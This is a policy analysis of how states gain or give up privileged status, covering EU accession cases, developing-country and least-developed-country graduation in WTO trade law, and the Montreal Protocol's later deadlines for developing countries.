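Readiness was not the main obstacle. *Forecasting candidate states' compliance with EU accession rules, 2017–2050* (Böhmelt and Freyburg 2017) used the records of earlier entrants to predict when Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Macedonia, Serbia and Turkey would be able to comply with EU law. Only Macedonia looked likely to do so by 2023, while Albania might struggle even by 2050. Yet in November 2026 the Commission issued accession roadmaps for Montenegro, Albania, Moldova and Ukraine, but not for North Macedonia. Albania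 may have reformed faster than forecast, or the EU may have become more willing to admit it. Either way, a neighbour that started further behind has overtaken North Macedonia, which is the point at which drivers in Hirschman and Rothschild's tunnel analogy begin to suspect foul play.

### Turkey

Turkey became a candidate in December 1999 and at first behaved as the model predicts. It abolished the death penalty, allowed broadcasting in Kurdish and reduced the army's role in politics, and the EU opened membership talks in October 2005. Both sides of the inequality favoured reform. Candidate status had made membership more believable, and the AKP, which won the 2002 election, wanted to weaken the military and judicial establishment for its own reasons.

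The promise of EU membership for Turkey soon lost credibility. The negotiating framework described the talks as open-ended and allowed for permanent exceptions to Turkey's rights as a member. Austria and France announced that they would put Turkish entry to a referendum, and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, spoke of a "privileged partnership" instead. In EU surveys between 2005 and 2010, 55 to 59 per cent of respondents opposed Turkish membership. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier report that most did so whether or not Turkey met the conditions, which left Turkey little incentive to reform.

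Cyprus complicated Turkey's accession talks. The island joined the EU in 2004 while still divided, and Turkey refused to extend its customs union with the EU to it. This breached a condition, so the EU blocked part of the talks. By 2017 about half the chapters were frozen, mostly because of vetoes from Cyprus and France. In 2018 member governments declared that the negotiations were at a standstill.

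It is debatable how much the fading promise of membership explains Turkey's turn away from democracy. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier regard Turkey as the clearest case of the EU losing influence as its promise lost credibility. But the government's reasons to resist reform grew over the same period. Once the AKP had subdued the army, further reform would mostly have limited the AKP itself, and after the failed coup of 2016 the government was even less willing to free the courts. A credible offer might have strengthened the reformers without outweighing the government's interest in keeping power. The relationship never broke down altogether. Turkey has kept its candidacy and its customs union with the EU, and it continued to adopt EU rules where they suited it. It also responds to nearer rewards from other bodies. For example, it reformed its financial controls to leave the FATF grey list.

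### The 2004 entrants and Montenegro

The ten countries that joined in May 2004 had negotiated for only four to six years. The reforms were expensive for most of them, but membership was close and few leaders on either side doubted that it would come. The EU also showed that it would reverse a low placement. In 1997 it left Slovakia out of the first group of negotiators because of Mečiar's record on democracy. Slovak voters replaced his government in 1998, talks opened in 2000, and Slovakia joined on the same day as the first group. The EU's conditions had not changed Mečiar's behaviour, but his successors could still gain entry by meeting them.

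| Case | Talks opened | Main obstacles | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten entrants of 2004 | 1998 or 2000 | Domestic reforms | Joined after four to six years |
| Turkey | 2005 | Cyprus, opposition within the EU, democratic decline | Standstill declared in 2018 |
| Montenegro | 2012 | Reform of courts and administration, disputes with Croatia | 25 of 33 chapters closed by November 2026 |
| North Macedonia | 2022 | Vetoes by Greece, France and Bulgaria | No accession roadmap in November 2026 |

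A country's conduct after entry is rare evidence of why it complies, because it has already received the largest reward. Compliance in the single market did not slip, although the model predicted that it would. Between 2008 and 2015, most of the newer members had fewer infringements of EU law than most of the older ones, with Poland the main exception. Fear of punishment may explain part of this, since the Court of Justice can still fine offenders. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier also point to research showing that countries which had built specialised offices for EU law before entry did better afterwards, which looks more like habit than fear.

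The EU has strong means of demoting a state before it joins but weak ones afterwards. Governments in Hungary from 2010 and Poland from 2015 weakened democratic checks on their power. The other members could do little about it, because they must all agree that a member has seriously breached EU values before its rights can be suspended.

Montenegro is the closest to EU entry of the current candidates. It applied in December 2008, opened talks in June 2012 and had closed seven chapters by early December 2025. It closed five more that month and another in January 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Montenegro closes 13th EU accession chapter but faces challenges ahead*. The total reached 18 in July and 25 on 19 November, according to The Brussels Times' *Montenegro nears EU accession goal as two more negotiation chapters closed* (2026). Montenegro closed 18 of the 25 chapters in under a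 year, after more than thirteen years of talks.

Montenegro did carry out reforms. Parties worked together to pass EU-related laws, and constitutional changes strengthened the independence of judges, prosecutors and the central bank, according to Libnanews' *Montenegro* (2026). But the EU had changed too. Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who chaired the accession conferences, called enlargement a "geopolitical necessity", as quoted in European Western Balkans' *Montenegro closes two more chapters with EU, reaches 18 out of 33* (2026). The sudden acceleration is consistent both with a government working harder because the reward was near and with a Union judging candidates more kindly because it wanted new members for strategic reasons.

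Montenegro is also easy to admit. It has about 630,000 people, and no one is alarmed by its budget needs or future votes. Even so, according to Європейська правда's *ЄС закрив переговори з Чорногорією ще за двома розділами* (2026), disputes with Croatia threatened Montenegro's timetable until it recently took steps to settle several of them. The Commission considers that Montenegro has met all the closing benchmarks, but member governments have yet to decide on eight chapters. Under the Commission's roadmap, the treaty would be signed in June 2027, and Montenegro hopes to join in 2028. Its European affairs minister, Maida Gorčević, argued in Report's *Montenegro closes 25 of 33 chapters in EU membership talks* (2026) that the EU has to decide on time once candidates meet their benchmarks if it wants to keep their confidence.

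If Montenegro joins the EU, the effect on its neighbours will depend on whether they think their own situations are similar. Serbia and Albania might. North Macedonia has less reason to, because Bulgaria could still veto its accession.

### Benefits before membership

Several proposals would shorten the wait by granting the benefits of membership in stages. The *Template for Staged Accession to the EU*, which two think tanks in Brussels and Belgrade published in 2021, would give candidates more funding and a larger role in EU institutions as their scores improve. New members would at first lack some veto rights. EU leaders endorsed the general idea of gradual integration in 2022. The EU has since offered the Western Balkans up to €6 billion in grants and loans for 2024 to 2027 under a growth plan, and the Commission pays out the money as governments complete agreed reforms. Countries in the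 region have also begun to join the EU's system for cheap payments in euros.

The external incentives model and past experience both support the approach. In the model, a payment due next year loses little value through delay, and each one that arrives gives a government evidence that the EU keeps its word. The promise of visa-free travel produced quick reforms in the Western Balkans. Croatia cooperated with the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia when the EU made the start of talks depend on it, and Serbia entered a dialogue with Kosovo when its path to membership would otherwise have closed. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier use these cases to argue that near and certain rewards can persuade governments to comply even when doing so is politically very difficult.

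Croatia and Serbia were taking steps towards membership, and smaller benefits may be less effective if membership becomes less likely. In *EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighbourhood*, Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2008) studied 36 countries near the EU from 1988 to 2004 and found that the EU's offer of membership in return for reform had strong and robust effects on democracy. Money and market access can support technical changes such as new customs software, but they are unlikely to persuade a leader to accept courts that might convict him.

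Critics also fear that the halfway stage will become permanent. Once a candidate trades freely with the EU and receives much of the money, member governments feel less pressure to admit it, and its own government may settle for the benefits without the harder reforms. The students' muted response to a 2 per cent quota lends some support to this worry. A fixed timetable for moving between stages would help, but the proposals cannot oblige members to admit the candidate in the end.

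Dividing accession into stages gives a hostile neighbour more chances to object if every stage needs unanimity. The growth plan avoids this because the Commission checks the reforms, approves the payments and can redirect money that a government fails to earn. Germany and Slovenia have proposed letting a qualified majority approve the intermediate steps in the accession talks, while keeping unanimity for the final decision. Under that rule, North Macedonia could have opened its negotiating clusters despite Bulgaria's objection, but it would still have needed Bulgaria's vote to join.

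Partial benefits are also easier to take back than membership. The EU can stop a payment or close a programme, but it has no procedure for expelling a member. The Commission's plans for Montenegro include monitoring until the day of entry and a clause to postpone entry if serious setbacks cannot be corrected in another way. Such safeguards may persuade doubtful governments to vote yes. A candidate can accept them more easily if the treaty defines a serious setback in advance, since otherwise opponents could use the clause to block a candidate that has met the criteria.

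## Leaving developing-country status in trade law

In trade law a higher rank usually means fewer privileges, so many governments try to delay it, whereas candidates for the OECD and the European Union work for years to gain a higher rank. A country's privileges can end when it gives them up, when the UN takes it off a list, when its income crosses a fixed threshold, or when an importing government withdraws them.

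### Who counts as developing

The World Trade Organization (WTO) sets basic rules for trade among its members, which numbered 164 in 2022. The provisions that ease those rules for developing countries are called special and differential treatment. Hoekman and Özden, in *Trade Preferences and Differential Treatment of Developing Countries*, describe two central elements: tariff preferences that richer countries grant without asking for anything in return, and more freedom for developing countries to protect their own industries. Developing countries may also get extra time to carry out new obligations. *Status of Developing Countries*, from Japan's trade ministry (METI), counts 155 special and differential treatment provisions. Ornelas (2016), in *Special and Differential Treatment for Developing Countries*, gives their formal goal as export-led growth.

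No WTO agreement defines a developing country. Members decide for themselves whether to claim the status, and about three-quarters have done so. Cui (2008) argued in *Who Are the Developing Countries in the WTO?* that self-designation gives these members little certainty. The uncertainty is clearest in tariff preferences, because each importing government chooses which countries benefit from its scheme and can drop one that still calls itself developing.

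The WTO uses the UN's list of least developed countries, so a country cannot declare itself least developed. When the General Assembly votes to change a country's listing, that country's rights under trade agreements also change.

### How a country leaves the UN list

The UN's Committee for Development Policy sets a higher income threshold for leaving the list of least developed countries than for entering it. At the 2024 review, a country could enter only if its income per head was below $1,088, but it passed the income test for leaving only if that figure was above $1,306, according to the United Nations' *Least Developed Countries Category*.

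A country can graduate while still poor because it needs to pass only two of the three tests at two successive reviews. Nepal had not reached the income threshold when the committee recommended its graduation in 2021. A country can also qualify on income alone, which in the 2021 review required $2,444 a head, twice the ordinary threshold, according to the United Nations' *Graduation from the LDC category*. The committee also considers the country's own views and studies of how graduation would affect its economy.

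Only eight countries had left the least-developed-country category by the start of 2026: Botswana in 1994, Cabo Verde in 2007, the Maldives in 2011, Samoa in 2014, Equatorial Guinea in 2017, Vanuatu in 2020, Bhutan in 2023, and São Tomé and Príncipe in 2024. All have small populations, and none exported manufactured goods on a scale close to Bangladesh's, so their departures are a poor guide to what happens when a large exporter has to leave.

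Between the Assembly's decision and the departure date, the government prepares a "smooth transition strategy", the UN's term for a plan to manage without the benefits. The government reports to the committee every year for the first three years of the strategy and every three years after that, according to Prothom Alo's *UN letter to Bangladesh, preparation progressed to be informed by October*.

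Some benefits also continue after graduation. The European Union and the United Kingdom each keep their preferences for another three years, according to Textalks' *UN Extends Bangladesh's LDC Graduation to 2029* (2026). The United Nations' *WTO deal on LDC graduation* (2023) describes a WTO decision that encourages other importers to phase out duty-free access but does not oblige them to. The United Nations' *WTO Smooth transition support measures* (2024) reports that WTO ministers agreed in March 2024 to let graduates keep special procedures in trade disputes and access to technical assistance for three years. IISD's *WTO members review challenges options for graduating LDCs* describes an earlier proposal by the least developed countries to keep all their WTO support measures for 12 years after graduation.

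### Bangladesh, Nepal and Laos

In 2021 the General Assembly gave Bangladesh, Nepal and Laos five years to prepare to leave the least-developed-country category, instead of the usual three, because of the pandemic. All three were due to leave on 24 November 2026. Laos left that day, but Bangladesh and Nepal had obtained another three years.

Their scores do not explain the difference. At the 2024 review Bangladesh did better than Laos on every measure:

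| Measure | Threshold for leaving | Bangladesh | Laos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head | $1,306 or more | $2,684 | $2,503 |
| Human assets index | 66 or more | 77.5 | 74.8 |
| Vulnerability index (lower is better) | 32 or less | 21.9 | 29.8 |

Laos was also in financial difficulty. Its public and publicly guaranteed debt was 87 per cent of national output in 2025, and interest took 16 per cent of government spending, compared with 10 per cent for health and education together, according to The Straits Times' *Laos ends 55 years on UN list of least developed countries*.

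Laos has less to lose in trade than Bangladesh, where nearly three-quarters of exports depend on preferences reserved for the least developed countries. Nearly two-thirds of Laos's goods exports go to its South-East Asian neighbours and their free-trade partners, and should remain duty-free, according to CafeF's *Lào đạt thành tựu lịch sử sau 55 năm* (2026). The main exceptions are farm goods sold to China and clothing sold to the European Union. The government hopes to qualify by 2029 for a different EU scheme that would put low or zero tariffs on the clothing. The General Assembly was also considering a resolution asking Laos's partners to maintain trade support until 2031.

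In March 2025 Bangladesh's interim government, led by Muhammad Yunus and in office since the 2024 uprising, considered delaying the country's exit from the least-developed-country (LDC) group, then decided to leave in 2026 as scheduled. Prothom Alo's *Graduation from LDC group in 2026 as scheduled* quotes his press secretary as saying that the transition would increase the country's dignity. Business groups wanted another five or six years. That September an adviser to Yunus, Anisuzzaman Chowdhury, publicly doubted whether Bangladesh had an acceptable reason to ask for a delay and said it was better placed than Nepal or Laos.

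The elected government that took office in February 2026 asked for a delay the next day, according to *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation deferred by 3 years*. Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation postponed by 3 years to November 2029* reports that in its letter the government blamed the pandemic, war in Ukraine, instability in the Middle East, irregularities in the financial sector and the political transition. Most of these troubles had begun before the interim government decided to go ahead with graduation. The new government weighed them differently, probably in part because it answered to voters and the garment industry.

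Nepal applied in May, after Bangladesh, for more time before graduation. The Hans India's *UN extends Nepal, Bangladesh’s LDC graduation preparatory period to 2029* reports that Nepal cited weak growth, conflict in West Asia and slow progress with its transition strategy, and that officials had warned that losing preferences could affect up to 35 per cent of employment in productive sectors. Citing slow progress creates an awkward incentive, because a government that prepares well weakens its case for a delay.

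The UN committee responded favourably to Bangladesh's request for a delay. The General Assembly approved the delay in October, in a session chaired by its president, Khalilur Rahman, who was also Bangladesh's foreign minister. France, Canada and the European Union supported the delay but pressed for reforms. In the resolution, the Assembly asks Bangladesh to continue its reforms and report on them every year, according to Ajker Patrika, but sets no penalty if it does not.

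Three countries are too few to prove that trade losses drive these requests. Laos also has a one-party government, which exporters may find harder to pressure. Still, the governments' decisions match their dependence on trade preferences much better than they match the UN's measures of readiness.

### An income line for export subsidies

WTO members replaced discretion with fixed criteria for deciding which developing countries may use export subsidies. The WTO's subsidies agreement bans these subsidies, which are payments or tax breaks that a company receives only if it exports. Annex VII exempts countries for as long as the UN classifies them as least developed. Part (b) of the annex also exempts certain named developing countries, each until its income per head reaches $1,000 a year.

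In 2001 WTO ministers meeting in Doha settled how to apply the $1,000 line:

1. The WTO's staff take World Bank figures for each named country's income per head and convert them into constant 1990 dollars, which removes the effect of inflation.
2. A country loses the exemption once the result has reached $1,000 for three consecutive years.
3. It keeps the exemption if its latest income in current dollars is still below $1,000.
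4. If its income later falls back below $1,000, it regains the exemption.

The figures in the WTO's *Annex VII(b) of the Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* (2013) make it possible to follow the rule country by country:

| Country | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | $1,023 | $1,041 | $1,066 | Exemption over |
| Sri Lanka | $989 | $1,039 | $1,153 | Still exempt |
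| Guyana | $1,003 | $1,013 | $928 | Still exempt |
| India | $871 | $926 | $966 | Still exempt |

Sri Lanka's income fell $11 short of the $1,000 threshold in 2009, so it kept its exemption and could see that one more year above the threshold would end it. Guyana had two qualifying years before its income dropped, which reset the count to zero. Adjusting for inflation made the difference for India, whose 2011 income was $1,521 in current dollars but just under $1,000 in 1990 dollars.

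Neither India nor its competitors could change these results by lobbying, because no vote takes place. The ministers had also decided that if members could not agree by 1 January 2003 on how to calculate constant dollars, a formula proposed by the committee's chairman would apply, and it did. Countries therefore could not keep the privilege simply by prolonging the technical talks.

India graduated in 2017, when the WTO's staff published figures showing its GNP per capita above $1,000 for each year from 2013 to 2015. The United States then challenged several Indian export schemes. India accepted that it had graduated but claimed eight more years to phase out its subsidies, because the WTO's subsidies agreement had given other developing countries eight years. Sri Lanka supported India, arguing that it was inequitable to give poorer countries no phase-out when richer ones had received one.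 A WTO panel rejected the claim in 2019. The eight years ran from the agreement's entry into force in January 1995, so they had expired for everyone in January 2003. Five members, including India, had proposed in 2011 that the period start at each country's graduation, but WTO members had never adopted the change.

The panel also thought that India had been treated fairly, because it had kept its subsidies for 22 years without having to reduce them and because a three-year test gives a government warning. This reasoning is mostly persuasive, but the figures come out about two years late, so a country may learn that it has crossed the threshold only after the three years are over. A short phase-out after graduation would have solved this problem without weakening the threshold.

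Automatic graduation did not ensure compliance. India appealed the ruling while the United States was blocking appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which soon had too few members to hear cases. *Leveling the Playing Field* notes that the appeal left the ruling without binding legal effect. The subsidies committee has had a milder compliance problem with other developing countries. Nineteen of them had received extensions that ended in 2015, and by April 2026 four of those had still not filed their final notifications, according to ABS News Service's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026).

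The income line also fits badly with the UN list. Bangladesh is not among the countries named in part (b), so it will lose the exemption when it leaves the UN list, whatever its income in 1990 dollars. Pakistan, a rival in textiles, is named there, and its income by that measure was only $647 in 2011. The United Nations' *Goods Council addresses high number of trade concerns, notification issues, LDC graduation* (2022) reports that the least developed countries proposed that graduates with incomes below $1,000 keep the exemption. In their 2024 decision, WTO ministers left the question for further work.

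### The American proposal of 2019

The United States wanted objective tests for all developing-country privileges. In January 2019 it criticised self-designation in a 45-page paper, and in February it proposed four criteria, as reported by Monicken (2019), in *U.S. proposes categories to prevent WTO self-designation as developing*. A member would get no special treatment in current or future negotiations if it met any one of them:

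- It belongs to the OECD or has begun the process of joining.
- It belongs to the G20, a group of large economies.
- The World Bank classifies it as a high-income country.
- It accounts for at least 0.5 per cent of world trade in goods.

South Korea met all four tests. China and India met those for G20 membership and share of trade, although India's income was only around $2,000 per person. Costa Rica met the OECD test because it was then in accession talks, so a government could have lost privileges just by applying to join an organization that might still reject it.

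The United States based its case on the differences among countries that call themselves developing. If a country that supplies a large share of the world's manufactured goods can still claim the same flexibility as a poor one, other members will be reluctant to offer much flexibility to anyone. But two of the four tests, G20 membership and share of trade, measure size, so a populous country can meet both while most of its people remain poor, and a small, rich country may meet neither.

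According to *The continued relevance of S&DT in favour of South countries* (Raja, 2019), China, India, South Africa and Venezuela replied within days that self-declaration was a fundamental rule and had proved the most appropriate approach. They pointed to their lower income per head and to the much larger subsidies that rich countries pay per farmer. They were objecting both to the criteria and to having others decide their status. Better criteria might have answered the first objection, but not the second. That October, India, China and the WTO's African members repeated that developing countries must assess their own status.

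The proposal failed because WTO members decide such matters by consensus, which let the objectors block it and protected the countries with privileges. The United States then turned to measures it could take alone. In a presidential memorandum of July 2019, it threatened to stop treating certain countries as developing in the WTO and directed its officials not to support those countries' membership of the OECD, according to Kelley Drye's *Developing Country Status Up for Debate at WTO*.

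### Giving up future claims

Several governments made concessions, each by its own declaration. Brazil agreed in March 2019 to begin forgoing special treatment in WTO negotiations, while the United States backed Brazil's bid to join the OECD. Singapore made a similar commitment that September, and South Korea in October. In September 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, announced at the UN that China would not seek new special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations.

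None of these declarations removed existing rights. Suppose a new agreement gives developed members two years to comply and developing members seven. South Korea would now accept two years, but it would keep the benefits it had obtained under earlier agreements, including its heavy protection of rice. To give up the status itself, it would have to stop calling itself developing and surrender those older benefits.

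China has also kept its status. It describes itself as the largest developing country and still claims solidarity with the others. When it joined the WTO in 2001, it accepted less special treatment than usual on some subjects, so it had less to give up than a typical developing member. A declaration in the WTO does not affect a country's position elsewhere. The ozone treaty, for example, has its own definition of a developing country.

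The sacrifice was also small because the promises concerned future agreements, and WTO members seldom conclude new ones that cover the whole membership. The announcement may have hurt China less than continued criticism would have, especially when China wanted to present itself as a defender of the trading system against American tariffs. If negotiations revive, however, these commitments will make it harder for large economies to demand the longest deadlines.

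### When the importer withdraws the preference

Since the 1970s many industrial countries have each run a Generalized System of Preferences (GSP) scheme, charging lower tariffs on selected goods from developing countries. Each country can remove beneficiaries from its own scheme. In 1989 the United States removed Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, which had become highly successful exporters.

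Özden and Reinhardt (2005), in *The perversity of preferences*, examined how removal from the GSP affects a country's own trade policy. They modelled the choices of a small country and tested the model on data from 154 developing countries from 1976 to 2000. They found that removed countries adopted more liberal trade policies than those that stayed in the programme.

In ordinary trade bargaining, a country lowers its own tariffs to obtain lower ones abroad, so its exporters have a reason to lobby against protection at home. When a foreign government gives them preferential access without asking for anything in return, they no longer need to lobby. Once the preference ends, exporters need their country to offer something in return for access, and lower tariffs at home are the obvious offer.

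The main difficulty in measuring how removal from trade preferences affects a country's tariffs is selection. Importers tend to remove successful exporters, which might have opened their markets anyway. Suppose that removed countries cut their average tariff by eight percentage points over a decade and the others by three. If the removed countries would have cut theirs by six points while keeping their preferences, removal accounts for only two points, although the gap between the groups is five.

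In their 2002 working paper, Ozden and Reinhardt report that the results held after a statistical correction for this problem and under many different measures of trade policy. The correction requires a factor that makes removal more likely but does not affect the country's tariffs in any other way. Such a factor is hard to find here because Washington may, for example, remove a country during a wider trade dispute and press it to lower its tariffs at the same time. The finding is therefore good evidence that preferences can weaken the case for reform, but less certain evidence of how much a given country would change its trade policy if it lost them.

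Özden and Reinhardt concluded that developing countries may do best by joining fully in reciprocal bargaining. Even if they are right about the long run, a more open trade policy ten years later does little for a garment worker who loses her job when tariffs rise. The study also concerns trade policy rather than income, and a country can liberalise without becoming richer.

### Why governments resist

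Bangladesh's garment exports could face roughly $3.5 billion a year in duties once the country loses its least-developed-country preferences, before counting any lost orders. Bangladesh exported about $38.7 billion of ready-made garments in the year to June 2026. The estimate assumes that 73 per cent of those exports used the preferences, the same share as for its exports overall, and would then face the average tariff of 12.5 per cent. Transitional access to the European and British markets would postpone much of the expense. With the new graduation date, duty-free access to the EU could last into 2032.

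The burden of graduation falls on factories that know exactly what they stand to lose and can lobby ministers. The benefits, such as prestige and perhaps a better reputation with investors, are spread widely and harder to measure. Prestige mattered to Yunus's government, but it was not enough to bind the next one. Governments gave up privileges more readily when the loss lay in the future, as in South Korea, or when other trade agreements covered most of it, as in Laos.

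A trade preference can help a country grow enough to lose it. Duty-free access helped Bangladesh build the garment industry that raised its income past the UN's threshold, so the country now qualifies to graduate partly because of exports that would suffer when it does. A government in that position can sincerely fear graduation even though it meets the criteria. But every extension also gives exporters a reason to use the extra years to lobby for another. Bangladesh has already had two extensions, and the Assembly will face the same pressure in 2029 if the country's factories still depend on the preference.

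## Later deadlines for developing countries under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol sets later deadlines for developing countries, but nearly all the duties eventually become the same for everyone. The advantage therefore expires on set dates, without a vote. Governments agreed the treaty in 1987 to limit the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, beginning with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage, replaced many CFCs, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced both. HFCs do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so the parties (the states that have joined the treaty) added them through the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

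### Who gets the extra time

Article 5 of the treaty contains the rules for developing countries, and the countries that use them are known as Article 5 countries. *Article 5*, the text in force as published by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN office, sets two conditions. The state must be a developing country, and its yearly consumption of CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, must have been below 0.3 kilograms per person when the treaty took effect for it. A country that started above this limit could still qualify if its consumption fell below it before 1999.

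The same figure then served as a ceiling. A country of 50 million people could consume at most 15,000 tonnes a year, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone. It could therefore use more of these chemicals for a while to meet its "basic domestic needs", but it could not build a consumer market on the American scale before the controls applied.

The treaty does not define "developing country". The parties agreed on a list at their first meeting in 1989 and have since decided which countries to add or remove. A government therefore cannot simply declare itself developing the way it can in trade law.

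Article 5 originally delayed each control by ten years, but the gap for CFCs grew to fourteen. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC use by 2000, which gave developing countries until 2010. Two years later the richer countries brought their date forward to 1996. The treaty required a review of the developing countries' position by 1995, including whether they were receiving the promised money and technology. After the review, the parties kept the ten-year delay but counted it from the London dates, so the richer countries' earlier deadline did not change the deadline for developing countries.

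| Chemicals | Other countries | Article 5 countries | End point |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1996 | 2010 | Zero, apart from approved essential uses |
| HCFCs | 2020, with a small allowance for servicing old equipment until 2030 | 2030, with a small allowance, mainly for servicing, until 2040 | Zero, apart from approved essential uses |
| HFCs | 2036 | 2045 for most, 2047 for ten hot countries | A cut of 80 or 85 per cent |

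The HCFC phase-out dates for developed and developing countries were once further apart. In 2007 the parties brought the developing countries' final date forward from 2040 to 2030 and said that funding should be sufficient to cover the faster schedule. Since January 2025 these countries have had to limit their HCFC consumption to 32.5 per cent of its average in 2009 and 2010.

### The HFC schedule in three countries

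The Kigali Amendment divides Article 5 countries into two groups. Group 2 consists of Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Group 1 consists of all the others. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing for the tenth anniversary, explains that Group 2 countries received more time because some alternatives to HFCs work less well in very hot climates.

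Each country's HFC limits are percentages of a baseline, which is its average HFC use in certain years plus part of its old HCFC baseline. Suppose, for example, that Japan, Brazil and India each averaged 100 units of HFCs in their base years and had an HCFC baseline of 40 units. These quantities are invented, but the percentages and dates come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex F*.

| Step | Japan | Brazil (Group 1) | India (Group 2) |
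|---|---|---|---|
| Base years | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Baseline | 100 + 15% of 40 = 106 | 100 + 65% of 40 = 126 | 100 + 65% of 40 = 126 |
| Freeze | None | 126 from 2024 | 126 from 2028 |
| First cut | To 95.4 in 2019 | To 113.4 in 2029 | To 113.4 in 2032 |
| Limit in 2036 | 15.9 | 88.2 | 113.4 |
| Final limit | 15.9 from 2036 | 25.2 from 2045 | 18.9 from 2047 |

Brazil and India can at first use more HFCs than they did in their base years, because HFCs were still replacing HCFCs there. India has the latest deadline but accepted a slightly deeper final cut than Brazil. Both countries will still use some HFCs after the final cuts.

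Setting the baseline after the deal gave countries an incentive to use more HFCs in their base years. If India consumed 30 extra units in one base year, its baseline would rise by 10, and it could use 10 more units in every year of the freeze. HFC production and consumption in Article 5 countries peaked in 2022, the last base year for Group 1, and then fell before any limit applied to them. The Secretariat's draft calls the fall a significant achievement, but some of the earlier rise may have come from companies and governments building up their future allowances.

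### Who pays

In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance in developing countries, meaning the extra expense that the treaty causes. If a refrigerator factory would have spent $500,000 on new equipment anyway, but has to spend $800,000 on equipment that works without HCFCs, the incremental cost is $300,000. A committee with seven members from developed countries and seven from developing countries has to agree the amount. The Fund also pays for training customs officers and technicians, and for the government offices that collect data and issue import licences.

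Under Article 5, developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" effective funding and technology transfer. A country that has done all it can, but cannot comply because the help was inadequate, may notify the Secretariat. The other parties must consider its case at their next meeting, and may not use the non-compliance procedure against it until they do. The decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries and most of the others, so the donors cannot dismiss the complaint on their own.

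The Multilateral Fund's listed budgets for 1991 to 2026 total about $6.2 billion. This overstates the new money, because unspent funds appear again in later budgets. For example, according to IISD, $475 million of the $540 million budget for 2021 to 2023 was new. The Fund reports $295.6 million in support for the HFC phase-down over the past decade in *US$295.6 million. Five bridges. One decade of turning commitments into cooling*.

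In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, only $360 million of it new, the Ozone Secretariat reported. The previous three-year budget was $965 million. The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, so the package covers between 41 and 57 per cent of it. The Secretariat still calls the support adequate. The shortfall matters because most developing countries have to make their first real cut in HFCs in 2029. If they miss it, they could plausibly argue that the donors did not meet their own obligations.

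### Trade with states outside the treaty

Article 4 of the protocol restricts trade with non-members in the controlled chemicals and in some products that contain them. A country that stayed out could therefore lose its supply of CFCs and export markets for its refrigerators. The threat was weak when few states belonged but grew as more joined, and the economist Scott Barrett has argued that this helped make membership nearly universal.

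A state could avoid the ban without signing the protocol, but only if it kept to the protocol's controls on CFCs. The 1987 text, as printed in Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), East Germany's official law gazette, allowed imports from a non-party if the parties found that it fully complied with the controls and had submitted data to prove it.

### Changing category

Slovenia, Cyprus, Malta, Romania and Croatia all left the developing-country list at their own request, while preparing to join the European Union or after joining. EU law already required them to phase out the chemicals faster than Article 5 did, so the extra time was of little use to them. They gave up the status because EU membership was a larger reward, and the ozone treaty offered them no reward for doing so.

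After the treaty began, the parties also allowed Georgia, Moldova, South Africa, Kyrgyzstan, Armenia and Turkmenistan to move into the developing-country group. South Africa had already been phasing out CFCs on the richer countries' schedule, and promised not to ask the Fund to pay for commitments it had made before its reclassification.

South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have kept Article 5 status but do not ask the Multilateral Fund for money. This leaves more for poorer countries and lets the three countries keep the later deadlines. It depends on their goodwill, since Article 5 has no income test and no procedure for removing a country that has become rich. OECD membership makes no difference either, as South Korea, Mexico, Chile and Turkey are all members and remain Article 5 countries.

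The ceiling of 0.3 kilograms does not force richer countries to give up their status. The article does not provide that a country exceeding the ceiling loses that status, and even the richest country can stay below it because it covers chemicals that all parties have now had to phase out.

The lack of an exit rule no longer matters for CFCs, because the deadlines have passed for everyone, but it will matter for HFCs for another twenty years. In 2040 Singapore will still be entitled to half its baseline, while France will be limited to 15 per cent. China, the largest producer of HFCs, is in the same group as Singapore and can also receive money from the Fund. Fixed dates limit how long such mismatches last, but whenever the parties add a new chemical, the old list of developing countries applies to it as well.

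### Compliance and the CFC-11 emissions

The parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals they control, according to the Secretariat's November report. When a country reports figures above its limit, a committee of ten parties asks for an explanation and agrees a plan with it for returning to compliance. The parties usually offer help first, but they can also warn the country and, as a last resort, cut off its supply of the chemical. The parties adopted nine decisions under this procedure in November 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). All but one of the countries outside Article 5 met their first HFC targets, and almost all those in Group 1 met the 2024 freeze, although a few had to correct errors in their baselines.

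The procedure starts from government reports, so it misses production that governments conceal or do not know about. The largest known failure of this kind involved CFC-11, a chemical once used to make insulating foam. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006, so the amount in the atmosphere should have fallen at a steady or increasing rate. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by around 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, and concluded that someone was probably making the chemical again.

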